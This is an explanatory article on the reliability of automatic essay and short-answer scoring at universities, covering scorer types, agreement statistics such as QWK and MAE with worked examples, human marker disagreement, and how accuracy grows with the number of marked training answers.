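# The reliability of automatic essay and short-answer scoring in higher education, and the effect of small training sets

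## What automatic scoring systems are and how they produce a mark

Automatic scoring uses software to mark students' written work. Testing companies have sold such software since the late 1990s, mostly for standardised writing tests. Since ChatGPT and other general-purpose language models appeared, universities have begun to try it on coursework and examinations. An automatic scorer takes its marking standard either from answers that people have already marked or from written instructions to a language model. How far a university can rely on the marks depends a good deal on which source the scorer uses, how many marked answers the university has, and whether the students wrote essays or short answers.

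### Essays and short answers

Essay scoring is the judgement of extended writing, usually against a rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks. The rubric for one task in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, reserves the top score of 6 for essays that take a clear and insightful position, support it with compelling reasons, connect the ideas logically, vary their sentences and contain only minor errors. In their survey of the field, *Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng separate qualities of content, such as persuasiveness and coherence, from qualities of the surface text, such as grammar and fluency. A grammar checker can assess much of the surface, but persuasiveness is far harder to score because it may depend on what the argument means.

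Short-answer scoring checks whether a few words or sentences contain the required content. Style and spelling usually earn no marks. Full-mark answers to the same short question tend to be similar, whereas first-class essays on the same topic may have hardly a sentence in common. A short-answer scorer typically errs by missing a correct point expressed in unexpected words, or by crediting a false statement that contains the right terms. An essay scorer is more likely to misjudge the overall quality of the work, for instance by giving style more weight than content. Many examination questions call for a paragraph or two, and scorers can make both kinds of error on these answers.

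### One answer, four scorers

In an invented example, a first-year biology lecturer sets a three-mark question: why does a red blood cell burst in pure water? The rubric gives one mark each for stating that water enters by osmosis, that dissolved substances are more concentrated inside the cell than outside, and that an animal cell has no wall to resist the pressure. A student writes: "The salt inside the cell draws water in by osmosis, so the cell swells until its membrane bursts." The lecturer gives this answer two marks.

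The oldest scorers that learn from marked answers work on features, which are properties of a text that a person has chosen and a program can count. For essays these include length, word types, readability and the similarity between the essay and the question. For the osmosis answer, suppose the developer picks three: the number of words, and whether "osmosis" and "wall" appear. The developer then collects marked answers, which are student answers that already carry a human mark, and divides them. The scorer learns from the training set. The test set stays out of the learning, so that it can show how accurate the scorer is on answers it has not met. What the scorer learns is a weight for each feature, usually the weights that make the squared differences between its marks and the human marks as small as possible. Suppose the result is:

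mark = 0.3 + 0.02 × (number of words) + 0.8 × (contains "osmosis") + 0.9 × (contains "wall")

The student's 18 words and one key term give 0.3 + 0.36 + 0.8 = 1.46, which rounds to 1. The point about salt adds nothing because no feature covers it. "The cell wall breaks because of osmosis" is wrong but scores 2.14, which rounds to 2. Real feature models have many more features and make fewer mistakes of this sort, but they cannot take account of anything their designers did not include as a feature. The number of marked answers they need is moderate by the standards of national testing. Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, a long-established commercial scorer, has needed about 500 for each question in high-stakes use.

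A neural network works from the text itself, with each word converted into a list of numbers, rather than from hand-chosen features. Li and Ng describe a 2016 design in which one layer combines neighbouring words into phrase-sized patterns and a second carries information along the length of the essay. The network then averages the results and calculates the mark from that average. It has too many weights to set by hand, and most start at arbitrary values. During training the software computes a mark for an answer, compares it with the human mark, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Gradually, answers of similar quality produce similar internal numbers. The network can learn to credit "the salt inside the cell" in this way, but only if enough training answers made the point like that and earned the mark. A network trained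 from scratch therefore needs at least hundreds of marked answers, and researchers have preferred thousands. With few, it is prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training set that do not hold for new answers.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on marked answers. Google trained its model BERT, for example, by hiding words in about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books and adjusting the weights until the model could fill the gaps. "Salt" and "dissolved substances" appear in similar contexts, so the model's internal numbers for them are already related before it sees any marked answers. The developer then adds a scoring layer and continues the training on marked answers. Like the older network, the resulting model takes in text and outputs a mark, but because it has already learned how English works, it only has to learn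 how the course awards credit. A few hundred marked answers per question are often enough for a usable scorer, though the number needed depends on the question, the mark scale and the consistency of the human markers.

A university that uses a prompted language model does no training. It gives the model a single text containing marking instructions, the question, the rubric and the student's answer. (Researchers call the instructions a "prompt", but often use the same word for the question.) The method is "zero-shot" if the input contains no marked answers and "few-shot" if it contains a few. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the examples affect only the output that follows. The output is also text, which for the osmosis answer might be "2 out of 3" and a remark that the student left out the missing cell wall. The model generates this text piece by piece, often choosing each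 piece partly at random, so a second run can produce a different mark. Jisc, a non-profit organisation that supports universities' digital infrastructure, runs a year-long UK trial of marking tools, and its *Formative First* (2026) reports that several institutions noticed slight differences between runs. The model generates the reasons beside the mark in the same way, and they need not describe how the mark arose.

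A prompted model has not been trained on locally marked answers, so its marks depend much more on the wording of the rubric. A lecturer deciding whether "salt draws water in" earns the second mark knows what the class was supposed to learn, but the model has only the rubric and its general training. An example answer in the instructions can settle the point. In the UK trial, participants found the tools more accurate and consistent where staff had written down their expectations explicitly from the outset, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, which gives no figures for this. *EduMark AI* (Deepshikha, 2025), an account of a system at Queen Mary University of London, recommends two or three examples each of excellent, good and poor work, so six to nine marked answers in all. The account calls this training, but it is few-shot prompting.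 It also suggests comparing models on five to ten anonymised assignments before choosing one, which is enough to expose a plainly unfit model but too few to measure accuracy. A prompted model needs a proper test set as much as a trained scorer does.

### From Project Essay Grade to language models

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began work on Project Essay Grade in 1964 and in 1966 published the case for scoring essays by computer. His program used countable properties, such as sentence length, as stand-ins for writing quality. Computing was too expensive for the program to be practical, so Page set it aside for about two decades, until desktop machines became available. Peter Foltz and Thomas Landauer first used the Intelligent Essay Assessor in 1997, on essays from their own undergraduate courses. Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric went into commercial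 use in 1998, followed in 1999 by e-rater, from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service. Early engines relied on hand-written rules. For example, Li and Ng recount that e-rater scored organisation by checking for a five-paragraph essay with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion. In the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, a scoring engine replaced the second of two human markers, and a person resolved any difference of more than one point between the two scores.

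In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a contest on the data-science site Kaggle in which 201 participants tried to predict the human marks on school students' essays. The ASAP dataset holds 12,970 essays on eight questions, with up to 3,000 on a single question, and includes stories, persuasive essays and responses to a source text. Most later research has used it for training and testing. Nine commercial vendors separately demonstrated their systems on part of the data, and the investigators reported that machines were as reliable as human markers. Critics objected that five of the eight sets contained paragraphs rather than essays, and that in four sets the official mark was the higher one whenever two human markers disagreed, which favoured machines that rounded up. Neural networks began to outperform feature models on this kind of data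 in about 2016, and fine-tuned language models followed a few years later. In 2024 Li and Ng reported that ChatGPT, prompted with a rubric alone or with a rubric and a few marked essays, did considerably worse than trained scorers, but the models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones they tested.

### Why national-test methods fit university courses badly

A national testing body can spread the work of training a scorer over a very large number of answers. If people mark 1,000 answers and the scorer then marks 100,000, people do about one per cent of the marking. But university courses commonly have between 30 and 300 students. A commercial engine needs 500 marked answers, which is more than four times the size of a class of 120. Even if 60 answers from that class were enough to train a scorer, and the lecturer kept another 30 as a test set, only 30 would remain for the scorer to mark,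 and building it would take longer than marking those 30 by hand.

The following year the lecturer sets new questions, partly so that students cannot copy old answers. Li and Ng note that a scorer trained on one question often does considerably worse on another, and that in practice it needs retraining on newly marked essays. Transfer is a scorer's ability to stay accurate on new questions, students or institutions, and a scorer without it is of little use to a course that changes every year. Reusing one question for five years would give the lecturer 600 answers from that class of 120, but by then model answers would be circulating among the students.

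Subject matter is a further obstacle. ASAP essays come from school students, and much of the marking concerns general writing skill. An undergraduate essay on contract law earns most of its marks for knowledge and argument, which fall under content in Li and Ng's division and are hard to score automatically. High accuracy on national-test data is therefore weak evidence that a system would mark essays accurately in a second-year law module. Prompted language models appeal to universities largely because they seem to avoid the training problem altogether.

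### How universities use scorers in 2026

The main attraction of automatic scoring is that it saves time. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of 50 students who each submit a 1,500-word economics essay. A marker who reads every essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on each will read and write 85,000 words in total for one assignment. Makers of learning-management software now advertise built-in AI grading, but actual use looks more modest. In a survey of teaching staff at the University of British Columbia, 288 said that they used generative AI for teaching. Of these, 18% drafted feedback with it and only 7% graded with it.

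Some universities use an automatic scorer to produce a first mark, which an academic then checks. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) describes the Jisc trial of Graide, a platform that drafts marks and feedback from rubrics and example essays for academics to confirm. Ten universities took part, and some ran it only on past assignments. The known weakness is that the drafted mark tends to become the default, as Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) points out.

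*How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) describes a compulsory computing module of about 230 students at Imperial College London in which a language model checks weekly coding exercises against detailed rubrics. A conventional algorithm then turns the model's findings into a mark that counts for a small part of the module. Robert Chatley, who runs the experiment, compared the tool's output with human feedback from earlier years and concluded that in most cases of serious disagreement the human marker had missed something. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own comparison, and it concerns program code, for which a rubric can be far more specific than for an essay.

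A scorer can also act as a second marker. Queen Mary ran EduMark AI alongside human markers on more than 200 lab reports, essays and posters. Deepshikha reports that the two agreed well in the middle of the range, but that the system marked weak work slightly too high and strong work too low. Marking 40 reports took about 230 minutes with the system and 610 without it, though Deepshikha does not say how much of the 230 minutes went on checking. In a University of Cambridge-led test on over 750 psychology essays, three language models also often misjudged the best and worst work, and they matched the human degree classification only about half the time.

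Universities are most comfortable using automatic scoring for practice work. Imperial's Lambda Feedback, which does not use a language model, has given more than 1,000 students immediate feedback on mathematical and technical problems, in courses where homework had sometimes received none. Jisc found that practice assignments are the best place to start with AI marking, because fast, detailed comments matter more there than an exact mark. Some institutions in its trial used the time they saved to set more exercises. A few universities distinguish between practice and graded work in their rules. The University of Sydney, according to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, bars AI-generated marks from work that counts towards a grade but allows approved tools for practice work and feedback, whereas the University of Melbourne lets AI support the evaluation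 of students' work as long as staff review the output and remain responsible for the judgement.

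## How agreement with human markers is measured, and how far human markers agree

Queen Mary and the Cambridge-led researchers both judged machine marks by comparing them with human marks. Nearly all evaluations of automatic scorers do this, because nobody has a more direct way to measure an essay's quality. The result depends on which statistic the evaluators choose and how good the human marks are, so readers can easily misjudge it if they know only the headline number.

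### The main statistics, worked on 100 answers

Suppose that 100 students answer a question worth 0, 1 or 2 marks, and that a lecturer and a scorer each mark every answer.

| | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer gives 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Lecturer gives 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Lecturer gives 2 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 65 | 20 | 100 |

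Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two marks are identical. Here that is 10 + 40 + 15 = 65 answers, or 65%. The figure is easy to understand, but a machine can score fairly well on it without reading the answers. A machine that gives every student a mark of 1 agrees with the lecturer on 50 answers. For essays, according to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), exact agreement from giving every essay the same mark can reach 60% or more.

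Some researchers also report adjacent agreement, which counts marks as agreeing if they differ by no more than one step. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' academic English, reports it because both the human and the machine marks clustered heavily around their averages. Adjacent agreement means little on a short scale, as Meadows and Billington (2005) point out in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*. In the example, both the scorer and the machine that always gives 1 have 100% adjacent agreement.

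Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the two marks, ignoring its direction:

MAE = sum of |machine mark − human mark| ÷ number of answers

The scorer is one mark out on 35 of the 100 answers and never two out, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.35. The machine that always gives 1 has an MAE of 0.50. Because MAE is measured in marks, it is probably the easiest of these statistics to explain to an examination board.

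Correlation (r) measures how far two sets of marks rise and fall together in a straight line:

r = covariance of the two sets ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread. The lecturer's marks have an SD of 0.70, the machine's 0.59, and the covariance is 0.245, which gives a correlation (r) of 0.59. Correlation does not reflect the general level of the marks. A machine that gave every essay ten marks more than the human marker did would correlate perfectly with that marker, even though every mark would be wrong. Correlation also depends on the marks being spread out. Meadows and Billington cite a demonstration by Stemler in which two judges agreed on 96% of cases but correlated at only 0.39.

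The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether a scorer is generous or severe overall:

SMD = (machine mean − human mean) ÷ √((machine SD² + human SD²) ÷ 2)

The means are 1.05 and 1.10, so the SMD is −0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about −0.08, which is tiny. But the machine gave an average of 0.5 to answers the lecturer marked 0, and an average of 1.5 to answers the lecturer marked 2. This bunching of machine marks towards the middle is called compression. The SMD does not reflect it because the two errors almost cancel.

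Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard statistic in research on essay scoring. It compares the disagreement in the table with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) ÷ (sum of w × E), where w = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

O is the number of answers that got mark i from the human and j from the machine. E is the number expected in the same cell if the machine had assigned its marks at random, and k is the number of mark levels. With three levels, a difference of one mark has a weight of 1/4 and a difference of two marks a weight of 1. The 35 answers that differ by one mark give an observed disagreement of 35 × 1/4 = 8.75. E for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the 100 answers. The lecturer gave twenty 0s and the machine gave sixty-five 1s, so E for that cell is 20 × 65 / 100 = 13. Over the whole table, the expected counts are 50 answers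 one mark apart and 8.5 answers two marks apart, which gives an expected disagreement of 12.5 + 8.5 = 21. So QWK = 1 − 8.75/21 = 0.58.

The machine that always gives 1 is one mark out on 50 answers, which makes its observed disagreement 12.5. Chance predicts exactly the same amount, so its QWK is 0, despite 50% exact agreement. (A scorer that does worse than chance gets a negative value.)

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a formula that makes clear what goes into the number:

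QWK ≈ r × (2 × machine SD × human SD) ÷ (machine SD² + human SD² + (difference in means)²)

The fraction after r equals 1 when the two sets of marks have the same mean and spread, and is smaller otherwise. In the example it is 0.98, so almost all of the shortfall comes from the scorer ordering the answers differently from the lecturer, and very little from its severity or narrower spread of marks.

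### Why values from different datasets are not comparable

If the same scorer marks a different group of students, only the mix of answers changes. It still scores half of the lecturer's 0s as 0 and half as 1. It scores 80% of the 1s as 1, 10% as 0 and 10% as 2, and it scores half of the 2s as 2 and half as 1.

| Lecturer's marks (0s / 1s / 2s) | Exact agreement | MAE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 74% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
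| 20 / 50 / 30 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 56% | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The scorer does best in the first class by exact agreement and MAE, but worst by QWK. QWK measures disagreement relative to the amount expected by chance. When most students deserve the same mark, chance produces little disagreement, so a few errors can lower QWK substantially. A researcher who reported 0.43 from one university and 0.65 from another might well conclude, mistakenly, that the second had a better scorer.

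Agreement figures also depend on the number of mark levels. Suppose the lecturer only wants to know who earned full marks, and merges 0 and 1. Exact agreement in the original class rises from 65% to 80%, because ten answers that the machine over-marked and five that it under-marked no longer count as errors, while QWK falls from 0.58 to 0.47. The effect also appears in real data. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists agreement figures for the essay questions from the Kaggle contest, two of which have a QWK of 0.72. The paired marks were the same 65% of the time on the question with a scale of 2 to 12, but only 29% of the time on the one with a scale of 2 to 24.

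UK degree work is nominally marked from 0 to 100, but markers may use only certain marks in that range. The Cambridge-led study *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found 17 permitted marks at Cambridge and Nottingham and 32 at Manchester Metropolitan. The standard deviation of the human marks was 6.8 at Nottingham and 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan. If marks follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a machine that gave every student the average mark would have a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 5.4 at Nottingham and 8.9 at Manchester Metropolitan. An MAE of 6 would therefore be respectable at Manchester Metropolitan, but at Nottingham it would be worse than giving every student the average mark.

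Corsi and colleagues partly address this problem by also reporting a normalised QWK, which is QWK divided by the highest value that the two mark distributions allow. This separates errors of ordering from differences in how markers use the scale. They also count marks within three points of each other as adjacent, and report how often human and machine agree on the degree class.

Papers often describe QWK values in words. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a convention in which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" and 0.8 or above is "almost perfect". It also warns that QWK is sensitive to the mark distribution and the scale. By these labels, the scorer in the table goes from moderate to substantial even though the way it marks does not change. A fair comparison of two scorers needs the same answers and the same human marks, and enough answers that any difference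 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How far university markers agree

The human markers in these calculations disagree with one another, in some subjects by a great deal. Much of the evidence on British universities is old, and Meadows and Billington give the fullest account of it.

Laming (1990) studied an examination at an unnamed university in which pairs of markers worked without seeing each other's marks. In one year the correlations between the two marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. In the second year they ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that the marks were too imprecise to support the degree classes that students received. Later authors do not always mention the second year. Corsi and colleagues, for example, quote only the first range, which makes human markers appear to agree more closely than Laming found.

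Dracup (1997) compared first and second marks for a psychology degree, after combining the pieces of assessment within each unit. The correlations ran from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. Optional units had fewer students and more erratic results, and in some the two sets of marks were not significantly correlated. But when Dracup averaged each student's marks over all units, first and second markers correlated at 0.93, and nearly all students' overall results could be expected to lie within two per cent of their true scores. Dracup therefore judged the degree classes reliable enough. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an average over many pieces of work can be reliable even when the individual marks are quite unreliable, provided that the errors are independent and so tend to cancel.

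In ordinary, non-blind double marking, as the *Report Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* describes it, the second marker can see the first marker's grade. Agreement may then be partly deference, and it is not a fair target for a scorer that never sees the human mark.

Other studies had many people mark the same work. Newstead and Dennis (1994) gave six undergraduate psychology scripts to 14 experienced examiners, all of them external examiners for other courses. Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, describes the most extreme result, an essay that one examiner marked at 85, an excellent first, and another at 50, on the border between a second and a third. With 14 markers, the gap between the highest and lowest marks will always be larger than the gap between a typical pair. Still, a 1969 report for the National Union of Students found an average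 difference of 19 marks out of 100 on individual scripts when five markers each marked a single three-hour essay by each of 50 candidates.

Agreement between markers varies a good deal by subject. Meadows and Billington report correlations of 0.9 or above for physics and electronic engineering examinations in the 1970s. In 1936, Hartog and Rhodes found an average correlation of only 0.44 between pairs of markers for history honours scripts. One pair had a correlation of −0.41, so they tended to rank the scripts in opposite orders. At the Open University in 1979, markers agreed most in mathematics and least in the arts, social sciences and education, but essay questions caused the most problems in every subject.

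Markers also do not always agree with themselves. In a study at California State University, markers unknowingly marked two essays a second time after a year, on a six-point scale. They gave the same score in 20% of cases and came within one point in 58%.

Even experienced assessors in the same department interpret and apply written criteria differently, according to Corsi and colleagues' summary of *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, 2016). To investigate how assessors use criteria, the study used a form of the repertory grid, an interview method from psychology in which people compare items and name the qualities that distinguish them. Two lecturers using the same rubric may both reward "critical analysis" but disagree about whether a given page contains any.

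Short answers are not always easier to mark consistently. In *Human Fallibility* (Haley, Thomas and colleagues, 2009), five experienced Open University markers applied a detailed marking scheme to real answers from an introductory computing course. They marked 50 answers to each of 18 questions, after ten practice answers per question that did not count. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance, but its values are not interchangeable with QWK. The average was 0.59, with individual questions ranging from 0.15 to 0.97. Agreement was almost perfect on a question asking students to pick out the parts of an email address, and lowest on one asking them to explain in two sentences when UK law allows someone to email a report containing personal data.

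On one question, which asked for an example of a computing standard and its purpose, one pair of markers agreed at 0.89 and another at 0.01. The markers could not go back and revise their marks, as they normally would, and nobody moderated the results, so real Open University marks are probably more consistent. Haley and colleagues' advice to compare human and machine agreement one question at a time is still good, because a scorer that averaged 0.57 against a human average of 0.59 could be far below the human markers on some questions and above them on others.

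Human marks are more consistent in national testing. *The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines* (2020) reports on two school essay tasks in which trained professionals scored organisation and elaboration out of 4 and spelling and grammar out of 2. Pairs of markers had QWKs of 0.75 to 0.84 and gave identical scores 70% to 79% of the time. Few lecturers get comparable training in a shared rubric, so an automatic scorer for a university course usually has to be trained and tested on less consistent marks.

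### What noise in the human marks does to measured accuracy

Researchers on marking commonly treat a mark as the sum of two parts:

mark = true score + error

The true score is the average mark that an answer would get from a very large number of similar markers. Error is whatever one marker adds or takes away on one occasion. Assume that two markers make errors of similar size, and that these errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true score. Then only the true scores make the two sets of marks rise and fall together, and the correlation between the markers is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores (variance being the square of the SD):

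correlation between markers = true-score variance ÷ variance of marks

Say this correlation is 0.6. Now imagine a perfect scorer, which gives every answer its true score. Its covariance with one marker's marks is simply the true-score variance, since the marker's errors are unrelated to it. Dividing by the two SDs gives:

correlation of perfect scorer with one marker = true-score SD ÷ SD of marks = √0.6 = 0.77

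No improvement to the scorer could legitimately raise this figure, because the 0.23 shortfall comes from the marker's errors. If the evaluators instead compare the perfect scorer with the average of two markers, some of the markers' errors cancel out. The reliability of the average is 2 × 0.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 0.75, so the ceiling rises to √0.75 = 0.87.

Uto shows that the same ceiling applies approximately to QWK when the scorer's marks have the right mean and spread, and tests this by simulation. Each run simulated 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10, and two markers who added random errors to those scores. With modest errors, the markers agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.90, and the true scores agreed with the markers' average at 0.96. With the largest errors, these figures fell to 0.48 and 0.80. A machine could therefore agree with the markers' average more closely than the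 markers agree with each other, particularly where human marking is poor, although many papers treat the agreement between two humans as the most that a machine could achieve.

An automatic scorer can be more accurate than its agreement with a human marker suggests, because the marker's own errors lower that agreement. If a scorer correlates at 0.70 with a single marker, and that marker would correlate at 0.6 with a colleague, the scorer's estimated correlation with the true scores is 0.70 divided by 0.77 (the square root of 0.6), or about 0.90. The colleague's would be 0.77. However, this correction assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to the marker's. A scorer trained on one lecturer's marks may also reproduce that lecturer's habits, in which case part of the agreement is shared error and the correction overstates the scorer's accuracy. The correction also requires two independent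 marks for at least some of the work. Corsi and colleagues had only one moderated mark per assignment, so they took their human benchmark from older studies.

The other consequence is that "as good as a second marker" can be a low standard. If an essay module has a mark SD of 10, its two markers correlate at 0.6 and marks are roughly bell-shaped, the markers will differ by about seven marks on average. Most British degree classes are only ten marks wide. The standard error of measurement, which is the SD of one marker's errors, is 10 × √(1 − 0.6) = 6.3 marks, so an essay with a mark of 62 could easily have a true score between the mid-fifties and the high sixties. In Laming's second year, a scorer could have matched the agreement between human markers while barely distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

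An automatic scorer that matches a human marker on single essays may still distort final degree results more than human markers do. Dracup's students had reliable averages because different people marked their units and made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. If one scorer marked every unit and always gave strong work four marks too few, a strong student's average would also be four marks too low.

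### Getting the same mark again, and getting the right one

A mark is reliable if the student would get it again, from another marker or from the same marker on another day. It is valid if it measures what the assessment is meant to measure. A program that awards one mark for every 25 words is perfectly reliable, because it always gives the same essay the same mark. It would probably also show some agreement with human markers, because students who know more often write more, but it would not be a valid measure of a student's grasp of contract law. Similarly, a university that gets a language model to repeat its marks exactly has removed one source of unreliability, but the repeated marks may still be wrong.

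In classical test theory, as Meadows and Billington explain, the validity of a test cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so marks that depend heavily on chance cannot be very valid. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, however, and increasing reliability can even reduce validity. A stricter marking scheme makes markers more consistent, but it also denies credit to good answers that the scheme does not cover. A scorer that required the words "dissolved substances" in the osmosis question would be more consistent than a lecturer using judgement, but it would fail the student who wrote about salt and understood the point.

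In the 1940s Stephen Wiseman had several people mark each school essay quickly and independently, then added up their marks. He chose markers who were consistent with themselves but preferred that they not agree too closely with each other, since each would see different merits in an essay. Brooks describes Cox's 1967 objection that pooling markers was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied two years later that this was true only if each marker was stubbornly self-consistent and hardly agreed with the others. He argued that when markers agree to a fair extent, their combined mark reflects a real consensus about the work.

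Pilliner's reply seems right but incomplete, because markers can also share a bad habit. In 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers' marks for the same geometry paper varied even more than marks for English. They suspected that some teachers were penalising an untidy script and others were ignoring it. Training all of them to penalise untidiness would have brought their marks closer together but made them a worse measure of geometry. The formula above treats a bias that all markers share as part of the "true score", so reproducing that bias counts towards a scorer's accuracy.

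Agreement statistics alone cannot detect this, and researchers have not often looked beyond them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 studies of automated grading tools in *Breakpoints in iterative development and interdisciplinary collaboration of AI-driven automated assessment*. Only two of the studies set out to evaluate validity and reliability, while ten evaluated technical performance and nine examined users' opinions of the tools. The search ended in October 2023, so the review missed most of the work on language models.

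## How accuracy grows with the number of marked answers

A trained scorer becomes more accurate as its training set grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Researchers show this with a learning curve, training the same scorer on, say, 100, 200 and 400 marked answers and measuring each version on the same test set. A university can use such a curve to judge whether the few dozen or few hundred answers from a course would be enough. However, most published curves come from school tests, and the largest studies start with more marked answers than most courses produce.

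### Short answers, from 100 to 1,600

Heilman and Madnani (2015), in *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance*, measured how accuracy changed with training-set size on 44 questions in mathematics, science and reading. Most of the answers came from middle-school pupils, and the average length ranged from 9 to 111 words, depending on the question. The scorer was a simple model that used an answer's words, its pairs of neighbouring words and its rough length. For each question and training-set size, Heilman and Madnani drew 20 random samples, trained a scorer on each and averaged the results.

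| Marked answers | Mean QWK | Worst question | Best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.343 | 0.782 |
| 200 | 0.649 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| 400 | 0.688 | 0.473 | 0.828 |
| 800 | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.851 |
| 1,600 | 0.747 | 0.590 | 0.863 |

Each doubling of the training set adds between 0.02 and 0.05 to the mean, but needs twice as many new marked answers as the doubling before it. The first doubling adds 0.05 and takes 100 more answers, while the last adds 0.02 and takes 800. The lower rows are less certain because some questions had too few answers for the larger sizes. The question with the fewest had 359 training answers, so the mix of questions changes from row to row, which may account for part of the difference.

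The flattening is probably due largely to how students word their answers. Suppose 3% of the students who answer the osmosis question write about salt instead of dissolved substances. A training set of 30 answers has a 40% chance of containing no such answer, and without one this kind of scorer cannot learn to credit the word "salt". With 100 answers the chance is 5%. A training set soon covers the common wordings, and after that new answers mostly add rare ones, each of which matters for only a few students.

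Differences between questions are larger than the effect of training-set size. At 100 marked answers, the gap between the best and worst questions is 0.44, about three times the mean gain from a sixteenfold increase in marked answers. Longer answers tended to go with lower agreement, while the number of mark levels made almost no difference. Heilman and Madnani also tried to predict the QWK for a new set of questions from training-set size, typical answer length and similar facts. The predictions were off by 0.03 on average for one group of reading questions but by 0.14 for the science questions. A lecturer therefore cannot rely on a general figure for how many marked answers a new question will need.

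An average over 20 samples also doesn't show how much results vary from sample to sample, and a lecturer has only one sample. Zesch, Heilman and Cahill (2015), in *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring*, drew 1,000 random training sets at each size, starting from eight answers. They used ten questions from a Kaggle contest on short answers, a companion to the essay contest of 2012, with answers mostly from 15- and 16-year-olds. On average, a scorer trained on about 100 answers had a QWK more than 0.10 below that of one trained on about 1,000. With very small sets, the worst of the 1,000 gave a QWK near zero, and the best came close to the result from all 1,700 or so answers. Most lecturers would get a result much closer to the average than these extremes, but a single good or bad result from a small training set is still weak evidence about the method.

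### Three kinds of scorer on the same essays

*The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines* compares a feature-based model, a neural network trained from scratch and BERT. The essays came from two school writing tasks and were marked separately for organisation, elaboration, and spelling and grammar. The training sets ranged from 500 to 15,000 essays in steps of 500.

The feature model's accuracy barely changed as the training set grew, and in some cases it fell slightly. The model has fewer than 100 features, so a few hundred essays are almost enough to set their weights, and more essays cannot help it measure anything the features leave out. The network trained from scratch has about 3.5 million weights. Its accuracy was low with few essays but rose steeply as more were added. On the smaller sets, training sometimes failed altogether because the weights never settled on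 useful values. With enough essays, the network matched the feature model on organisation and elaboration and in most cases overtook it.

BERT is far larger, with about 110 million weights, but because it was already trained on English, its accuracy starts high and mostly keeps rising as marked answers are added. The advantage was greatest for spelling and grammar, presumably because Google trained BERT on mostly correct English, and faulty sentences differ from that text.

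For a course with few marked answers, the choice of a pretrained model therefore matters a good deal, and it requires no extra marking from the lecturer. The comparison is limited because even its smallest training set was larger than most courses could provide. The researchers also trained so many scorers (2,700) that they could not adjust the settings of each one, which probably lowered the accuracy of the two networks more than that of the feature model.

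Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012) came closer to university conditions in *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*. They trained Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor on four essay questions for college-age students, starting with 50 essays and adding 50 at a time. Agreement rose until about 200 essays and then levelled off, with further essays improving it by less than 5%. Pearson sells the system and so had an interest in the result. The human marks were also unusually consistent, with correlations of about 0.9 between two markers, which a university essay module would rarely match.

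Foltz and colleagues also varied the number of essays with the lowest mark in a training set of 300, and found that the scorer performed best with about 20 to 40 of them. With only a handful, it made larger errors on weak essays. They advise having at least 10 to 20 examples of every mark. At Cambridge or Nottingham, where Corsi and colleagues counted 17 permitted marks, a lecturer would need at least 170 essays, and far more in practice because very high and very low marks are rare. The lecturer could merge neighbouring marks into bands, but the scorer would then give bands rather than exact marks.

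### One marker or two

A department that can pay for 200 markings could have one person mark 200 answers, or two people each mark the same 100. For a simple linear scorer, the error that comes from having a limited training set is roughly proportional to

(u + e) ÷ n

where u is the variation in true scores that the scorer's features cannot predict, e is the variance of one marker's errors, and n is the number of answers. With 200 single-marked answers this is (u + e) ÷ 200. Averaging two marks halves e, so 100 double-marked answers give (u + e/2) ÷ 100, which is the same as (2u + e) ÷ 200. This can never be smaller than the first figure. If markers' errors are random, it is therefore better to spend the money on more answers and to save double marking for the test set.

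Foltz and colleagues recommend the opposite, that two people mark every training essay. Across 87 school essay questions, they found that the scorer agreed more with human marks on questions where human markers agreed more with each other (correlation 0.73). But random errors in the human marks would produce this pattern even if every scorer were perfect.

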